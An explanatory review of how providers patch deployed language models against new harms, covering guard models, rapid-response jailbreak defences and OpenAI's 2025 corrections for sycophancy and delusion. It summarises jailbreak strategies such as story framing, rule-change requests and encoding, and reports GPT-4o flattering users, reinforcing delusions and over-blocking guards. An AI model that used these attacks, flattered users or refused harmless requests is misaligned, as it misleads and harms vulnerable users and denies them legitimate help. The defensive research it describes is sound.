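# Keeping deployed language models safe against new kinds of harm without retraining them

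## The problem: three ways a released model's defences fall out of date

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting which fragment is likely to come next. Its predictions depend on its weights, billions of numbers that the developer sets during training and that usually stay fixed after release. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT are language models that companies have trained further to hold a conversation and to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with fraud or self-harm. The company's safety policy lists these kinds of harm, which are called harm categories.

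Before release, developers test a model's defences against the harms and attacks they have thought of. After release, users make requests that nobody tested, attackers change their wording, and business customers train the model on their own data. Any of these can happen within days, while producing a new version of the model takes much longer.

### What protects a chat model

Part of a model's protection is in its weights. In safety training, the developer trains the model on examples of good answers, or on pairs of answers marked with the one people preferred, until it declines harmful requests on its own. This protection can weaken even if nobody changes the weights afterwards. OpenAI acknowledges in *Helping people when they need it most* that parts of the safety training may degrade in long conversations.

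The provider can also start every conversation with a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions. Changing it takes almost no effort, but a short instruction may not do much. In *Patching LLMs Like Software* (2025), Arif, Murugesan and colleagues added a one-line request for safe responses before the input to several models, and toxic output fell only slightly.

Many services add a guard model, a separate and usually much smaller model that checks the main model's inputs and outputs. *RSafe* (Zheng, Ji and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure. The guard checks the user's message against a list of policies and either blocks it or passes it to the main model. After the main model writes an answer, the guard checks the answer together with the message and either blocks the answer or releases it to the user. Because the guard has its own weights, a provider can replace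 it while keeping the main model frozen, with its weights unchanged.

### New harms, new attacks and lost safety

A guard can miss a category of harm that its training data didn't cover. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a user who asks how to download Netflix shows without paying. A guard trained on violence and weapons, but not copyright, passes the question as safe because the topic is outside its training data, even though the wording is ordinary. They report a similar miss by ShieldGemma-9B, a guard trained on dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexually explicit material, which failed to flag a user who wanted to live secretly, rent-free, in an abandoned ski lodge.

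A new attack type presents a familiar harm in a new form. An assistant that refuses to write a letter for swindling pensioners may write the same letter when the user asks for it as part of a story. The policy covers fraud, and the guard's training data included many examples of it, but none in this form. *Self-Evolving Defense* (Le, Gondi and colleagues, 2026) gives a sense of how much the form matters. On one open model, Meta's Llama Guard 3 cut the success rate of plain harmful requests from 25.9% to 2.8%. Against an adaptive attack, in which the attacker revises each attempt based on the last response, the same guard cut the success rate only from 50% to 39.9%.

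Later fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of data, can also make a model less safe. For example, a travel agency might pay to train a provider's model on its own booking conversations, after which the model answers some requests it used to decline. This can happen even when the agency's data contain nothing objectionable. The harm is already known and the user asks for it in plain words, but the model has changed.

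A defence that works against one of these may be useless against another, and there is direct evidence for the first two. In *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026) followed a commercial guard through six rounds of updates between April and June 2026. Each round added training data for one threat that the guard had missed in live traffic. They scored every version with F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that is high only if a guard catches most harmful requests and most of what it blocks is harmful. The scores for the first four rounds were as follows.

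| Latest addition to the training data | Score on the new attack type | Score on territorial misinformation | Score on physical-harm misinformation | Score on gambling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (guard as first deployed) | 72.7 | 21.6 | 61.0 | 52.4 |
| A new attack type | 96.7 | 24.6 | 71.3 | 58.1 |
| Misinformation about territorial sovereignty | 96.1 | 99.0 | 70.0 | 55.5 |
| Misinformation about physical harm | 95.6 | 98.9 | 99.2 | 60.0 |
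| Help with gambling | 95.2 | 99.4 | 99.6 | 98.6 |

Each correction fixed the threat it targeted but did little against later ones. Training on the attack type raised the score on territorial misinformation by only three of the nearly eighty points it was missing. More surprisingly, training on one sort of misinformation did nothing for the other. The only sizeable gain on an untargeted threat was on physical-harm misinformation, where the score rose from 61 to 71 after the first round, still far below the 95 that the guard's makers required for release.

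The same experiment included AdaptiveGuard, a rival system that looks for inputs of unusual form and fine-tunes itself when it finds them. It scored 93.6 on the new attack type and 18.8 on territorial misinformation. Its detector never flagged either sort of misinformation, because those messages look like ordinary traffic. These are a vendor's results on its own product. Two of the authors work for Sangfor Technologies, which sells the guard, and most of the test requests came from its customers. Ming and colleagues checked the attack types against independently published attacks, but no public test existed for the new categories.

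A customer's fine-tuning can weaken the refusals trained into the main model, but it doesn't change the weights of a guard outside that model. If the refusals are lost, nothing stops the harmful content that the guard misses. A provider who updates the guard every week therefore still needs to test the fine-tuned model without it.

### Why developers avoid full retraining

Repeating the safety training of a large model takes a lot of computing, newly curated data and lengthy checks before release. Even a small guard is slow to update by hand. At Sangfor, staff had to find each new attack, sort it, label examples, retrain the guard (1.7 billion weights, small by current standards) and redeploy it. Each threat took between a few days and two weeks, and the team handled three or four a month. Automating most of the steps cut this to 16 to 24 hours per threat, including about two hours of human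 work. The automated system closed 14 of 15 new threats in two months. It failed on an attack in a language for which it generated poor training data.

Retraining can also undo earlier work. All of a model's behaviour depends on the same weights, so an adjustment that fits new examples can worsen the handling of old ones, which researchers call forgetting. Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, observed it in guard models of three sizes, which they fine-tuned on five domains of harm one after another. The first domain was misconduct by AI agents, such as deleting a user's emails without permission, and later ones included cybercrime and social harms. As the domains accumulated, the guards got worse at identifying the kind of harm in a conversation. Mo and colleagues also point out that after a full retraining, someone has to recheck every decision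 the old version got right.

The standard remedy for forgetting is replay, which means mixing earlier examples into the new training. Ming and colleagues start each round from the original base model and train on everything kept from all previous rounds. After the sixth round, the guard still scored 96.2 on the attack type from the first. This is practical for a model of this size, but for a frontier model it would mean redoing all the safety training for each new threat.

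### What "without retraining" can mean

Of the changes developers can make without retraining a model, the smallest is to write new text. A provider can rewrite the system prompt, or use a guard that reads a written policy at run time, such as the one in OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025). To cover a new category of harm, the provider adds a paragraph to the guard's policy. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) released a set of protections for teenagers as prompts. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI*, the internal tool behind the guard lets OpenAI update policies faster than it could retrain a classifier. Somebody still has to notice the new category and be able to describe it, a limitation that Zheng and colleagues acknowledge in their own guard.

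A safety memory is also text, but the system writes much of it. The memory holds past attacks, or rules drawn from past failures, and the system searches it for entries relevant to each new request. Le and colleagues build a memory from the defended model's own failures, while Kim, Miculicich and colleagues (2026), in *LiSA*, build one from users' reports of mistakes. Kim and colleagues warn that a handful of reports can lead to refusals that are much too broad.

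Ming and colleagues take the larger step of retraining the guard while keeping the main model frozen. Mo and colleagues split the guard into several specialists, so that handling a new threat means adding one specialist and adjusting the router, the component that selects which specialists receive a conversation.

Other methods change the main model's computation without changing its weights. A safety patch is a small removable add-on. Arif and colleagues propose one that consists of a learned prefix, a string of numbers placed in front of every input, which adds 0.003% to the parameters of a seven-billion-parameter model. A steering vector is a direction that the operator adds to the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while producing an answer. A local weight edit, by contrast, alters selected weights in the main model, so the model is no longer strictly frozen. It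 is the most invasive option short of full retraining.

Authors describe nearly all of these methods as working "without retraining", or something close to it. Le and colleagues call their stored rules "training-free", and no weights change. Arif and colleagues offer a fix "without requiring model retraining or replacement", but they train the prefix in two stages. Mo and colleagues speak of "avoiding full-system retraining", but they train a new specialist and update the router on a sample from every domain, including old ones. *SHARD* (2026) uses the phrase most loosely, saying that a new harm domain needs only a category name and no "retraining of the classifier", although the method works by fine-tuning the main model. Readers can compare such claims better by asking which weights changed, who had to supply examples, and how much needs retesting.

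### Measuring a defence against rare harms

Attack success rate is the share of harmful attempts that obtain the harmful result, so lower is better. But a system that refuses everything also scores zero, so researchers pair this measure with the false refusal rate, the share of harmless requests that the system blocks or refuses (usually called the false positive rate for a guard or a single rule). The same guard can be too lenient with some requests and too strict with others. Before its updates, Sangfor's guard caught only 43% of harmful gambling requests. It caught 97% of one new type of attack, but it also blocked 67% of the harmless requests written in the same style.

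To test whether a defence copes with new harm categories, researchers remove all examples of one category from the training data and test on that held-out category alone. Testing on a dataset that is new to the guard gives weaker evidence, because the dataset's categories may overlap with those in training.

Percentages of this kind can sound excellent but mislead badly when the harm is rare. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests a day, of which 1,000 belong to a new harm category. Its staff write a rule that catches 90% of the harmful requests and has a false positive rate of 0.1%.

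| | Blocked | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Harmless requests | 9,999 | 9,989,001 | 9,999,000 |
| All requests | 10,899 | 9,989,101 | 10,000,000 |

Only 900 of the 10,899 blocks are correct, or about 8%. The other 92% fall on people who did nothing wrong. Catching all 1,000 harmful requests would raise the share of correct blocks only to 9%, while cutting the false positive rate to 0.01% would raise it to 47%.

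The assumed rate of one in 10,000 is realistic for some harms. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* estimates that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and says such conversations are hard to detect and measure because they are rare.

This difficulty is hard to see in test sets because harmful requests are common in them. The updated Sangfor guard caught 98.9% of harmful gambling requests with 1.5% false positives, for an F1 of 98.6. Those figures imply that close to half of the test set was harmful. If only one request in 10,000 were harmful, the same two rates would mean that fewer than one in a hundred blocked requests was actually harmful. The guard would presumably do better in real use, because most everyday requests look nothing like requests about gambling, but a buyer can't work out how much better from the test score.

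Staff can test a new rule silently before it blocks anybody. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a system that ships each new policy as a configuration file and first applies it to a sample of live traffic without changing what users see. On the invented service, a sample of 100,000 requests would produce about 100 false alarms, enough for a fair estimate of the false positive rate. It would also contain about ten harmful requests, far too few to show what the rule misses. To measure that, the staff would need a separate collection of harmful examples, and they may have hardly any for a new category.

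## ChatGPT in 2025: flattery, delusion and emotional reliance as harms not tested for

OpenAI spent much of 2025 correcting behaviour in ChatGPT that its pre-release tests had not covered. Most of the people affected wanted an opinion, reassurance or company rather than forbidden material, and the model agreed with them too readily, sometimes when they were losing touch with reality. OpenAI described its corrections in public posts that give fairly exact dates, but it also made nearly all the early measurements itself.

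### An update that flattered users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out a new version of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and endorsed what they said whether or not it was sensible. OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model also fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* retells an example from Bloomberg in which ChatGPT wrote affirmations in praise of hunger when a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for them.

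The cause was the model's training. OpenAI uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Several reward signals score the answers on such things as correctness, safety and whether users like them. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

Adding user approval as a training signal can change a model's behaviour by making flattery score higher than honesty. Suppose a user presents a poor business plan. An honest answer scores 8 on the main signal and 4 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. The honest answer wins if only the main signal counts, but if user approval makes up 30% of the total, the flattering answer wins by 6.9 to 6.8. OpenAI's early assessment was that the new signal and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone,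 together weakened the main signal, which had limited flattery.

The update passed the tests then in use. It generally did well on automated tests of skills and behaviour. The safety tests mostly checked whether a malicious user could obtain something harmful, although some covered questions about suicide and health. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new version. The trial was poorly suited to finding the fault because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that had helped cause the fault.

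Some of the expert testers who chat with each model before release said this model's behaviour felt slightly off. But no release test measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI's written policy for its models, the Model Spec, already discouraged it. OpenAI relied on the favourable numbers and released the model, which it later called the wrong decision.

By Sunday 27 April, user feedback and internal monitoring had made the problem clear. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt. It says this quickly reduced much of the harm, but it gave no figures. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week, so even a few days of exposure could have affected many people.

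A rollback removes only what the latest update introduced. The outside critique *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* argues that ChatGPT had been reinforcing some users' delusions well before April and that the update made the problem worse. If so, the restored version had that problem too.

### Delusion and dependence

On 4 August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. The same day, it introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions, but published no measurement of their effect. GPT-5 became the default model that month. According to OpenAI, it gave poor responses in mental health emergencies over 25% less often than GPT-4o.

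OpenAI's first safeguards had concentrated on acute self-harm. In its post of 26 August, OpenAI gave the example of someone who has not slept for two nights and cheerfully says they are invincible and can drive around the clock. ChatGPT might treat this as play and encourage the belief by asking curious questions. OpenAI was also adjusting the thresholds of its filters, which sometimes rated messages as less serious than they were, but a self-harm filter would have little to block in this example because the person hasn't mentioned self-harm or asked for anything forbidden.

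OpenAI's next measure was routing, which means sending a message to a different model from the one the user selected. On 2 September, in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), OpenAI said it would soon send conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, which works through the context at length before answering. In OpenAI's tests, such models had followed safety guidelines more consistently.

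Within four weeks, OpenAI was testing the router on live conversations. After users reacted strongly, ChatGPT's head, Nick Turley, explained that the switch applied to individual messages and was temporary (quoted in Willison, 2025). OpenAI has not published separate results for routing. The method also depends on detecting distress and on having another model that already handles it better.

OpenAI brought new training to users on 3 October, when it updated the default version of GPT-5. The update came 60 days after the company acknowledged GPT-4o's failures with delusion and dependency, and more than five months after the rollback.

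### Defining and testing the new categories

To train and test a model on emotional reliance, OpenAI first had to define a bad response. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes how the company wrote detailed guides, called taxonomies, that cover the signs of each problem and good and bad ways of responding. The new emotional reliance category includes users who appear to be attached only to ChatGPT, at the expense of friends, obligations or their own well-being, but not users who just enjoy talking to it.

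When a user shows signs of delusion or emotional reliance, the right response is usually a careful answer rather than a refusal or a block. If a user says they prefer talking to an AI to talking to people, the updated model should answer warmly, say that it can't replace other people and ask what makes these conversations easier. If a user believes that passing aircraft are inserting thoughts into their head, it should take the fear seriously, say plainly that aircraft can't do this and encourage the person to seek help. A guard that can only pass or block messages can't write such answers, and the false refusal rate doesn't measure their quality.

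More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners helped with this work by writing model answers, rating responses or giving general guidance. When several clinicians judged the same response, they agreed on whether it was desirable in 71% to 77% of cases, so a written taxonomy gives a single answer to some questions on which qualified people still disagree.

OpenAI then built new test sets of difficult conversations. It added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests for future models. After the April failure, it had already promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block a release over serious problems with a model's behaviour or personality.

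Existing health tests were a poor substitute for tests of these harms. HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of 5,000 health conversations, contains 332 about mental health, of which about three (0.9%) concern psychosis, according to *Making Medical AI Benchmarks Clinically Interpretable* (2026). A model could score well on HealthBench overall and still respond badly to almost every user with psychosis.

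### OpenAI's estimates and results

The October post gave the first estimates of how common these conversations were, along with three kinds of before-and-after comparison.

| | Psychosis, mania and delusion | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of weekly users showing possible signs | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Estimated fall in undesired responses in live traffic | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
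| Good responses on hard test conversations, August GPT-5 | 27% | 77% | 50% |
| Good responses on the same tests, October GPT-5 | 92% | 91% | 97% |
| Fall in undesired responses from GPT-4o to October GPT-5, as judged by clinicians | 39% | 52% | 42% |

These small shares of users amount to many people. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025 and more than 900 million by February 2026. Across that range, 0.07% is 350,000 to 630,000 people a week, and 0.15% is 750,000 to 1.35 million. The groups overlap, and OpenAI cautions that the estimates may change materially.

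Language models graded the test conversations. The large gains on them partly reflect how OpenAI built the tests, which it based on cases that its existing models handled poorly (*Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, 2025). A test made from one model's failures will give that model a low score, so almost any change will look like progress. OpenAI points out that the scores don't represent ordinary use.

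Clinicians found smaller improvements. They reviewed more than 1,800 responses and compared the October model with GPT-4o, not with the GPT-5 version it replaced, so part of the 39% fall for psychosis and mania may have come with the original GPT-5. If OpenAI's earlier figure of 25% measured the same thing, which is uncertain, the October update would account for a further fall of less than 20%. The clinicians came from OpenAI's network, although OpenAI describes them as independent.

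The live-traffic figures are closest to what users experienced, but OpenAI said little about how it graded those responses. For suicide and self-harm, it attributed the fall to both the new model and additional safeguards, so the effect of training alone is unknown.

The addendum also gives rough evidence that years of training on self-harm did little for a related problem. The August version of GPT-5 scored 87% on an existing test for self-harm intent but only 27% on the new one for delusion, psychosis and mania, though the way OpenAI selected the new conversations exaggerates the gap.

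After the October update, scores rose in ten of the eleven older categories. The gains ranged from about one point on threatening hate speech to 12.5 points on sexually exploitative content. The score for extremism fell by less than a point. OpenAI doesn't list everything that changed in the update, so these gains may be unrelated to the training on distress. On a test of short factual questions, accuracy fell from 46% to 44%.

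### Criticism, lawsuits and the position in late 2026

A 2025 commentary in Psychiatric Times questioned whether OpenAI's promises to psychiatric patients could be trusted, given its earlier conduct. The parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16, sued OpenAI in 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. OpenAI denied this and attributed any harm at least partly to his "misuse" and "unauthorized use" of the product (Hindustan Times, *From murders to suicides*).

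A California court later combined several mental health cases into one proceeding. In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), OpenAI responded that first filings often leave out relevant facts and promised to handle the cases with care. The law firm Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits in October 2026.

In another case, a woman with epilepsy died in February 2026, and her family alleges that GPT-4o had helped her to stop taking her seizure medication and to hide this from her doctors. According to Webtekno's *OpenAI'a Ağır Suçlama*, which draws on New York Times reporting, OpenAI replied that she had used an old model and that newer systems are better at detecting emergencies. Even if that is true, correcting only the newest model has limits, because the October 2025 training did nothing for people who kept using GPT-4o. A router that looks for acute distress may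 also miss a calm question about dosage.

Independent evidence supports OpenAI's claim that newer models are better. In August 2026, the research organisation Transluce published a study of 77 model variants from several companies, based on more than 50,000 conversations with simulated users in crisis. Automated judges found that the newest models reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2% to 36% of conversations, depending on the model. For GPT-4o and models of the same generation from two other companies, the range was 69% to 82%. Newer models almost never endorsed suicide, but they would still help with creative writing when its details suggested the user was writing about their own suicide. OpenAI and Anthropic supplied anonymised information about real conversations, and clinicians helped define the behaviours studied.

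In September 2026, OpenAI released its own broader test, described in *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). Earlier tests had focused on emergencies, but more than half of the new test's 1,215 synthetic conversations involve no acute problem. Diario TI's *OpenAI pone a prueba las respuestas de la IA sobre salud mental* cautions that the scores aren't independent clinical validation, because OpenAI designed the test, chose one of its own models as the grader and published the results.

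On 29 October 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model for ChatGPT's free users, to give shorter and less flattering answers. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) reports that the model's score on the new test, MentalHealthBench, fell from 51.73 to 48.68, with a standard error of about 0.97 for the new version. The drop is probably too large to be due to chance alone. Factual errors also increased on all six of OpenAI's measures. OpenAI released the update anyway, but it published the lower score, whereas in April 2025 it had no release test for the behaviour that went wrong.

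### Quick changes and new training

OpenAI could correct the April flattery within days because it had a better version to return to, but it had no such version for delusion and emotional reliance. Reminders and routing could reduce users' exposure while OpenAI worked on the model, but they did not change how GPT-4o itself responded.

Transluce's results also suggest that much of the later improvement is in the models themselves. Transluce compared chat apps with the same models accessed directly through developer APIs. The apps showed banners directing users to crisis services but were otherwise not generally safer. If filters and routing accounted for most of the progress, the apps should have been clearly safer.

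OpenAI has continued to combine both approaches. In May 2026 it announced two additions for users at risk. *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes the first, which lets adults nominate a person OpenAI may alert if its systems and reviewers detect a serious concern. The second is safety summaries, short notes that a separate model writes about worrying earlier conversations. ChatGPT can use these notes for a limited time when a later request might look harmless by itself.

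*Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that OpenAI also trained ChatGPT to use these summaries. In internal tests across several conversations, safe responses increased by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 52% in cases of harm to others. OpenAI did not give the starting rates, so a 50% increase, for example, could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%. Users showed no meaningful preference between ordinary answers written with and without the summaries. The summaries can change from day to day without changing the model's weights, but OpenAI still retrained the model to use them well.

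## Rapid response: adapting a filter after seeing one example of an attack

OpenAI's corrections to ChatGPT took months, partly because the company first had to work out what a bad response to delusion or emotional reliance looked like. When a provider already knows the harm and only the attack is new, it can respond much faster. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method that needs only one example of a successful attack.

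Rapid response is based on the assumption that some attacks will succeed. Attackers have publicly broken even strong defences within hours of release, and a decade of research into similar attacks on image-recognition systems has made little progress. The provider therefore watches for successful attacks and quickly blocks the whole class that each one belongs to.

### From one attack to an updated filter

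Suppose a user gets an assistant to write a letter for swindling pensioners by framing the request as part of a story. A monitor that reviews finished answers flags the letter. The provider then gives the user's prompt to another language model, which summarises how the attack works and writes about 1,000 variants aimed at other harmful requests, such as help with identity theft. Peng and colleagues call this step proliferation. Without the variants, a filter might learn to block letters to pensioners but miss the same story when it is used for a different request.

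The provider uses the variants, mixed with harmless requests, to update the guard that checks incoming requests. The strongest version of the method does this by fine-tuning the guard.

The provider then resets the guard's threshold, the score above which it blocks a request. Suppose the old guard blocked everything that scored above 0.5, which included 2% of harmless requests. After the update, the same threshold might block 5% of harmless requests, so the provider raises it until the figure returns to 2%. Otherwise, a guard that had only become stricter about everything could seem to have learned about an attack.

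The method assumes that the provider can recognise a harmful answer after sending it but can't check answers while the model is writing them. Such checks may be too slow or expensive, especially in services that display each word as the model produces it.

### Testing the method on six attacks

To test the idea, Peng and colleagues built RapidResponseBench, a benchmark of six known attack strategies. The strategies are rewording a request automatically, placing it inside another task, asking the model to change its rules, filling the prompt with examples, building up to a request over several messages, and encoding the text. The benchmark also includes a variant of each strategy that isn't used to update the defence, to imitate an attacker who modifies an old attack after it stops working.

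Peng and colleagues took the harmful requests from an existing collection, AdvBench. They used 100 for training, another 100 to test the defence against strategies it had seen, and a further 100 to test it against the unseen variants.

The three main models they defended were GPT-4o and two small open models from Meta and Mistral. Meta's Llama Guard 2 checked the inputs, and an automated judge decided whether each attack had obtained a harmful answer. They measured the false refusal rate on WildChat, a public collection of requests that people had sent to ChatGPT, with inappropriate content filtered out.

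The benchmark compares five ways of using the observed attack and its variants. All five keep the main model frozen, so they work even with GPT-4o, whose weights OpenAI doesn't publish.

| Method | What the provider adds or changes | What it trains | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard fine-tuning | A small adapter on the guard model | The adapter | Largest reduction on both seen strategies and unseen variants |
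| Regular expressions | A list of text patterns; any match blocks the request | Nothing | Strong on seen strategies, much weaker on variants |
| Embedding classifier | A simple classifier that reads a numerical summary of each request | The classifier | Much weaker on variants than on seen strategies |
| Few-shot guard | The five most similar known attacks, placed in the guard's prompt | Nothing | Loses less on variants than patterns or embeddings |
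| Defensive prompt | A reminder of the model's principles, added to the user's request | Nothing | Sometimes better on variants than on seen strategies |

The three methods that involve no training still need some preparation. A language model writes a regular expression for each known attack and variant, and revises the expression up to five times if it misses the attack or matches a harmless request. A similar process produces the defensive prompts, and the system looks up a suitable one for each new request.

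After one example of each strategy, guard fine-tuning cut the attack success rate more than 240-fold on seen strategies and more than 15-fold on unseen variants, averaged across the three main models. Regular expressions cut it more than 15-fold on seen strategies but lost much more of that reduction on the variants, presumably because a pattern that matches particular wording fails when the wording changes.

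The difference between a 240-fold and a 15-fold reduction matters a lot against a persistent attacker. If an attack originally worked half the time, a 240-fold reduction would lower its success rate to about 0.2%, and a 15-fold reduction to about 3.3%. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker would need about 330 tries for a 50% chance of succeeding at least once after the 240-fold reduction, but only 21 after the 15-fold reduction.

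Real attackers may succeed more often than the benchmark's attacks do, because the benchmark's variants are fixed, while an adaptive attacker would study the updated guard and revise the attack in response. Peng and colleagues warn that someone who knew how the response system worked might design attacks to exploit its weaknesses.

All five methods raised the false refusal rate on WildChat, and guard fine-tuning raised it least. But the harmless requests in its training data also came from WildChat, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the smaller increase is probably due in part to a better fit to WildChat. A harder test would use harmless requests that look like attacks, such as those from novelists and programmers.

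### How much the variants help

Guard fine-tuning depends heavily on the variants. When Peng and colleagues trained the guard only on the observed attacks, copied to fill a training set of the usual size, attacks succeeded 12% of the time, averaged over seen strategies and unseen variants. With 1,000 attempts at writing variants for each strategy, the success rate fell to about 1.3%. The variants roughly halved the rate of successful attacks against regular expressions and the embedding classifier. Defensive prompts did better than guard fine-tuning without variants, but hardly improved with them.

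The strength of the model that writes the variants made less difference than the number of variants. Peng and colleagues tried models with 8 billion to 405 billion parameters. Moving from the weakest to the strongest cut the attack success rate against guard fine-tuning by about 40%, although the improvement wasn't steady, and the other methods gained little. A provider with a limited budget would therefore do better to generate more variants than to pay for a stronger model.

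Some variants were unusable. For example, when the model that Peng and colleagues usually used for writing variants was told to request help making a bomb, it instead asked for a household device that could warn a community of an emergency. If such prompts stay in the training data labeled as attacks, the guard may learn to block a style of writing even when the request is harmless.

### Rapid response at Anthropic

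Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and employs two of the method's authors, has adopted the method for its Constitutional Classifiers, guards trained from a written policy. When Anthropic introduced them for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, they covered only biological weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the company looks for successful attacks. Slower, more accurate monitors review conversations afterwards, outside specialists search public forums and black markets, and the company pays researchers to report attacks that work across many dangerous questions. These payments ranged from $1,500 to $26,000.

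Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) includes a test on about 16,000 prompts from people it had invited to attack an earlier system. Anthropic split the prompts by date and trained a classifier on variants of those in the first half. The attack success rate on the second half fell from 11% to 0.53%. This test is closer to real use than the fixed variants in RapidResponseBench, because people wrote the later attacks while trying to get past a working defence. However, Anthropic gives only one figure for the whole second half, so the result doesn't show how well the classifier handled attacks that first appeared there.

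*JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), a benchmark for such tests, contains 3,900 attacks and 19,650 harmless requests from February to December 2023. Harmless requests also change over time, so a threshold that gives few false alarms in one month may give more later in the year.

Creating a new classifier for Anthropic's update took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one or two hours, although deployment could add days. The update raised false positives on a set of difficult biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic expects that more examples of harmless advanced biology would reduce this rate. For now, the increase is most likely to affect biologists with legitimate questions, and a test on everyday requests would barely show it.

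A year later, a single reported attack led to the suspension of two models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Amazon researchers found a way past its safeguards against misuse in hacking. After learning of their report, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and a related model on 12 June. Anthropic couldn't verify users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

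Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic maintains that the attack exposed only routine defensive work that weaker models could also do.

The new classifier also flags more harmless requests in ordinary coding, though Anthropic doesn't say how many more. Users had already complained that Fable 5 was too restrictive, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*. The 99% figure applies to the technique in Amazon's report. Anthropic gives no figure for modified versions of that technique, and Peng and colleagues' updated guards did noticeably worse on modified attacks.

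### One guard, ten attacks in sequence

Peng and colleagues updated each guard with examples of all the strategies at once. In practice, attacks arrive one after another, and each update could damage what the guard learned from earlier ones. In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) designed a guard for this situation. They worked with Transurban, a toll-road operator that had developed a customer chat assistant.

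AdaptiveGuard is built on GPT-2, an old, small language model with 137 million parameters. Its developers trained it to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, using only prompts in ordinary language that were under 100 characters long. It also flags prompts that resemble neither kind, on the assumption that a new attack will have an unusual form.

To do this, the guard turns each prompt into a list of numbers, f, and compares it with the average list for known harmless prompts and the average for known harmful ones. If μ is one of these averages and Σ records how the numbers normally vary together, the distance is

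d = √((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)).

This measure, called the Mahalanobis distance, gives more weight to differences in numbers that vary little. Suppose one number usually varies by about 10 and another by about 1, independently of each other. If a prompt differs from the average by 5 on both, the difference is 0.5 times the usual variation for the first number and 5 times for the second, so the distance is √(0.5² + 5²), or about 5. The guard takes the smaller of the two distances and flags the prompt if it exceeds a cut-off. In the best-performing version, 1% of the training prompts lay beyond the cut-off.

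The detector caught 95.5% of 1,050 attack prompts across ten types of attack, and 96.8% of the prompts it flagged were attacks. This implies about 33 false alarms among the test's 954 ordinary prompts, or 3.5%. The attacks may not have been entirely new to the detector, because Yang and colleagues had used 17,176 attack prompts from another collection to teach it what unusual inputs look like.

When AdaptiveGuard flags a prompt, it trains a small adapter on that prompt. It reached its best detection rate after two of these updates for a typical attack type and 38 for the slowest. Each update took about 0.6 seconds. The guard's F1 on ordinary prompts stayed at about 85, moving by at most 0.4 points. When Yang and colleagues updated all of the guard's weights instead, the F1 fell to 80, so training only an adapter reduced forgetting. However, they reset the guard to its original state before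 each attack type.

In a separate experiment, one guard trained on all ten attack types in sequence. When it used every available example, it caught 100% of the test prompts for each type. When training on each type stopped as soon as the guard caught 95% of that type, it caught 98% on average, with the lowest scores, 86% and 92%, on attacks that disguise the wording of a request.

Yang and colleagues scored the guard on each attack type after training it on that type. The results show that it could still learn a tenth attack, but not whether it still recognised the first, so the experiment doesn't establish their conclusion that the guard remembers earlier attacks. The test also contained no harmless prompts, so a guard that had started blocking everything would also have scored 100%.

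The later test by Ming and colleagues, which did include harmless requests, suggests that AdaptiveGuard doesn't just block everything. AdaptiveGuard scored an F1 of 93.6 on the new attack type, whereas a guard that blocked every request would have scored only 67 if half of the requests were harmful.

The detector's false alarms could cause trouble in a live service. Yang and colleagues updated the guard only on flagged prompts that really were attacks. If the detector also flagged 3.5% of a toll company's ordinary messages, and the guard learned to treat them as attacks, the guard might gradually block customers with unusual questions. Someone would have to check the flagged messages before the guard learned from them, which would take much longer than 0.6 seconds.

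### New harms and the first success

Rapid response works on a new attack because the provider already knows a lot about the harm. The monitor can recognise a harmful answer, and the model that writes the variants has a list of other harmful requests to work from. In RapidResponseBench, the test requests differed from the training requests but came from the same collection, so both sets probably contained the same kinds of harm.

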